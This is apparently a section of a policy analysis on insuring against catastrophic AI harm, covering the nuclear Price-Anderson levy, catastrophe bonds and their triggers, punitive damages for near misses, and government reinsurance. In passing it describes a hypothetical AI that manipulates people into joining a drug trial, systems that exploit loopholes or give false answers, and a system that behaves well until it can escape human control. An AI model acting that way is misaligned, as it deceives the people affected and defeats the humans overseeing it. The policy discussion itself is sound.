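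Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, describes the company's duty as a public benefit corporation to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. That duty may make its managers more careful, but it provides no money for victims.

### How nuclear operators share a loss

American electricity companies would not invest in nuclear plants without a limit on their possible losses. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now divides the cost of an accident into layers.

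The operator of a large nuclear plant first buys about $500 million of liability cover from private insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such plants share the excess, whoever caused it. Since 2023 this levy has been capped at about $158 million per reactor, with no more than about $25 million due in any year. At that rate, some 95 reactors would provide about $15 billion, compared with the estimate of about $13 billion by Trout and colleagues. Operators are not liable for losses above these two layers. The Price-Anderson Act commits Congress only to consider what further compensation victims need, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying for a third layer.

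If a nuclear accident costs $10 billion, insurers pay the first $500 million and reactor operators cover the rest through a levy of $100 million per reactor, spread over at least four years. If it costs $40 billion, the insurance and the levy together provide about $15.5 billion, and victims must ask Congress for the other $24.5 billion. No accident has yet triggered the levy, because even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers only about $71 million.

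Operators also learned from Three Mile Island how much they themselves could lose, since an accident can destroy a reactor worth billions. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits training, sends engineers from other plants to inspect each site, and pools incident reports. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers operators' own losses and gives discounts to plants that do well in these inspections.

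Serious incidents then became much rarer. Trout and colleagues give the inspections much of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline does not show how much the industry's own efforts achieved. Nuclear insurers did begin keeping more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests they believed the plants had become safer.

### From 95 reactors to five developers

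The levy is affordable because so many reactors share it. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same $15 billion, or $10 billion each to raise $50 billion. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would each owe $12.5 billion of the $50 billion, just as customers and investors were losing confidence in AI. Nuclear operators are less exposed to this problem because people still need electricity after an accident.

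The developers would also have less reason to inspect one another. A nuclear operator that neglects safety may destroy its own reactor, but an AI system could shut down a power grid without damaging its developer's computers. An AI mutual would therefore mostly cover harm to outsiders, which its members would care about only as far as the law made them pay for it. Nuclear operators also tend to serve different regions, so they lose little by showing one another their methods, but AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival company could learn valuable secrets.

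Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody has a reliable way to make very powerful AI safe. Inspectors could check that a developer guards its models against theft, but they could not certify that a model would behave well. A levy on American developers would not apply to foreign developers, or to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards.

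Weil also objects to the cap on liability. He argues that a cap makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims, because it would create by law the same problem that judgment-proof companies already have. Trout and colleagues reply that the Act gave investors the confidence to fund nuclear plants. That may be true, but AI developers have already raised far more than $100 billion without a cap, so the case for giving them one is weaker.

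### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors have far more money than insurers do, and catastrophe bonds use some of it to cover large losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for frontier developers. Investors put money into a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a specified disaster (the trigger) occurs, the vehicle uses some or all of the money for payouts. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

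The coupon has to be high because nobody knows the odds. AI Frontiers assumes an average loss of 2% of the investors' money a year and adds four to six times as much for the risk:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a bond of about $350 million to $500 million. The expected payout would be $7 million to $10 million a year, so the developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. In the ordinary premium formula, that is a loading of 4 to 6, compared with 0.3 in the first pooling example.

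AI Frontiers estimates that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. Even that would be at most a tenth of the loss that Trout and colleagues expect to be too large for private insurers to cover. At the same prices, a $50 billion bond would cost developers $5–7 billion a year.

With a fixed coupon, the bond would create the same moral hazard as insurance at a flat premium. The AI Frontiers proposal would therefore raise or lower each developer's coupon according to a "Catastrophic Risk Index" based on independent audits. The index would require measuring how safe each developer is, which is also the main difficulty in setting insurance premiums. Trout and colleagues make a similar objection and note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

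According to AI Frontiers, if nobody bought the bonds, that would be a sign that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors also avoid products they don't understand, so a failed sale would be weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

### Who decides that a catastrophe has happened

The trigger for a hurricane bond can be a wind speed that a public weather agency measures. AI has no equivalent measurement, and AI Frontiers discusses three substitutes.

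| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Closely matches the developer's liability | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount | Quick payment | The event may not match the harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No need to identify the developer at fault | Careful developers share the cost of others' failures |

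The World Bank's pandemic bonds show that the measurable event that triggers a payout can be a poor match for the harm. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because their trigger also required at least 20 deaths in a second country.

An AI trigger would be harder to verify than a count of deaths. The developer holds most of the logs that would show whether its model had caused a disaster, and the bond would pay some of the developer's bills. After an attack on a power grid, investigators might be unable to tell which model the attackers had used, or whether they had needed one. If the trigger were based on total losses across the industry, investigators wouldn't have to identify the model, but they would still have to decide whether the attackers had needed one. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money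 into escrow when a specified technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability. That would protect the money, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

A related proposal, the AI risk bond, lets each developer define its own trigger, on the grounds that any official list of AI failures would soon be out of date. The bond is meant mainly for current systems that find loopholes in their instructions or persistently give false answers. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand a higher return if they thought the bond was risky.

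Suppose investors believe that a system's impact, which is negative when it does harm, has an average of μ and a spread of s. They lose their money if the impact falls to a threshold τ or below. Under the logistic distribution that the proposal uses, the chance of this is

P = 1 / (1 + exp((μ − τ) / s))

If safe assets return 5%, investors who care only about the average outcome need a return of 1.05 / (1 − P) − 1 whenever the bond does not pay out. Investors who dislike risk, as the proposal assumes, would need more. With μ at 0, τ at −4 and s at 1, P is 1.8% and the required return is 6.9%. If the developer explains its system better and s falls to 0.8, P falls to 0.7% and the required return to 5.7%. Disclosure therefore makes borrowing cheaper, unless it reveals bad news.

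But the developer could get the same saving by moving the threshold from −4 to −5, which would make the system no safer and leave more victims unpaid. Investors lose money when a bond pays out, so they should prefer a narrow trigger rather than penalise it for being too narrow, as supporters of the bonds expect. They would have reason to penalise only a vague one. Somebody who represents the victims, such as a regulator, would have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

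The money must also still be there after the catastrophe. In 2008 four catastrophe bonds ran into trouble without any natural disaster, because Lehman Brothers, which had guaranteed the value of their collateral, failed. Later bonds have mostly kept their collateral in funds that hold US government debt, which usually keeps its value in a crash. But if an AI catastrophe disabled banks or payment systems, the bond's issuer might own good assets and be unable to sell them or pay anyone.

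Even if the collateral survived, investors would lose their money at a bad time, because an AI disaster would probably also cause AI companies' shares to fall. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That might make the bonds easier to sell, but the investors on the other side of those bets would lose more in the same disaster.

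### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the legal system. Weil proposes charging for the risk earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his hypothetical example, a system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would award them compensation, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe that a system that deceives people might have caused.

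Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion more than the developer could pay. The expected uncompensated harm is $200 million a year. Near misses should therefore cost the developer an average of $200 million a year, so the right award for each one depends on how often they happen. The last column assumes a court could collect at most $50 billion.

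| Near misses per catastrophe | Chance of a near miss each year | Punitive damages needed | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 100 | 1% | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | $200 billion | $50 million |

Suppose a precaution costs $60 million a year and halves the chance of both near misses and catastrophes. The developer would pay for it in the first two rows, where it saves the developer $100 million a year, but not in the last row, where it saves only $25 million. Weil accepts this limit, writing that if there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, even punitive damages are unlikely to make developers address the most extreme risks.

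The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. Weil himself describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. The proposal could make this problem worse, because developers would pay for near misses but not for hidden risk. In the first row, training that stopped a model from misbehaving visibly would save the developer the whole $200 million a year, even if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same. Developers would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses or settle with the victims privately.

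A court would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If one expert put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1 million, their damages figures would differ by a factor of 100. The US Constitution is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If the drug trial's victims received $10 million in compensation, a punitive award of $2 billion would be 200 times that. A statute that set the penalties in advance might be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, but no court has ruled on this for AI.

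Punitive damages also make ordinary insurance harder to arrange, and many American states bar insurers from paying them. Trout and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether the law should expand punitive damages for AI catastrophes or limit them to make the risk more insurable. They disagree partly about aims, since expanding punitive damages would put more pressure on developers, while limiting them would make it easier to arrange cover for victims.

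### The government as the last insurer

Several proposals leave the largest losses to the government. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme losses. The precedents include the Price-Anderson Act, crop insurance and the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created after September 11.

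Under the nuclear levy, operators pay for a rare accident that exhausts one operator's insurance, so each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. The middle tier would instead pool AI developers' frequent, smaller losses. This would give developers less reason to watch one another for signs of a catastrophe, because the government would pay for the catastrophe.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion AI disaster. Developers and their insurers would pay the first $15 billion, and the government would pay the other $85 billion. A precaution that cost $30 million a year and halved the chance of disaster would prevent $50 million of expected losses a year. If the government charged nothing for its cover, developers and their insurers would save only $7.5 million of that, so they would not pay for the precaution. If it instead charged its expected cost of $85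 million a year, and halved the charge for developers that took the precaution, their combined saving would rise to the full $50 million, and they would pay for the precaution.

Governments have not always charged for such promises. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard, although it also helped bring private insurers back into the market. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government modest net revenue.

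Refusing to create a backstop would not remove the moral hazard. If an AI disaster left millions of people without power or money, the government would almost certainly help them, and developers know this. Expecting a rescue weakens their incentive to take care, which Trout calls "charity hazard". An explicit backstop at least lets the government set a price and conditions in advance. Trout and colleagues suggest requiring better security and more disclosure in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models can help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. No private underwriter could run these tests.
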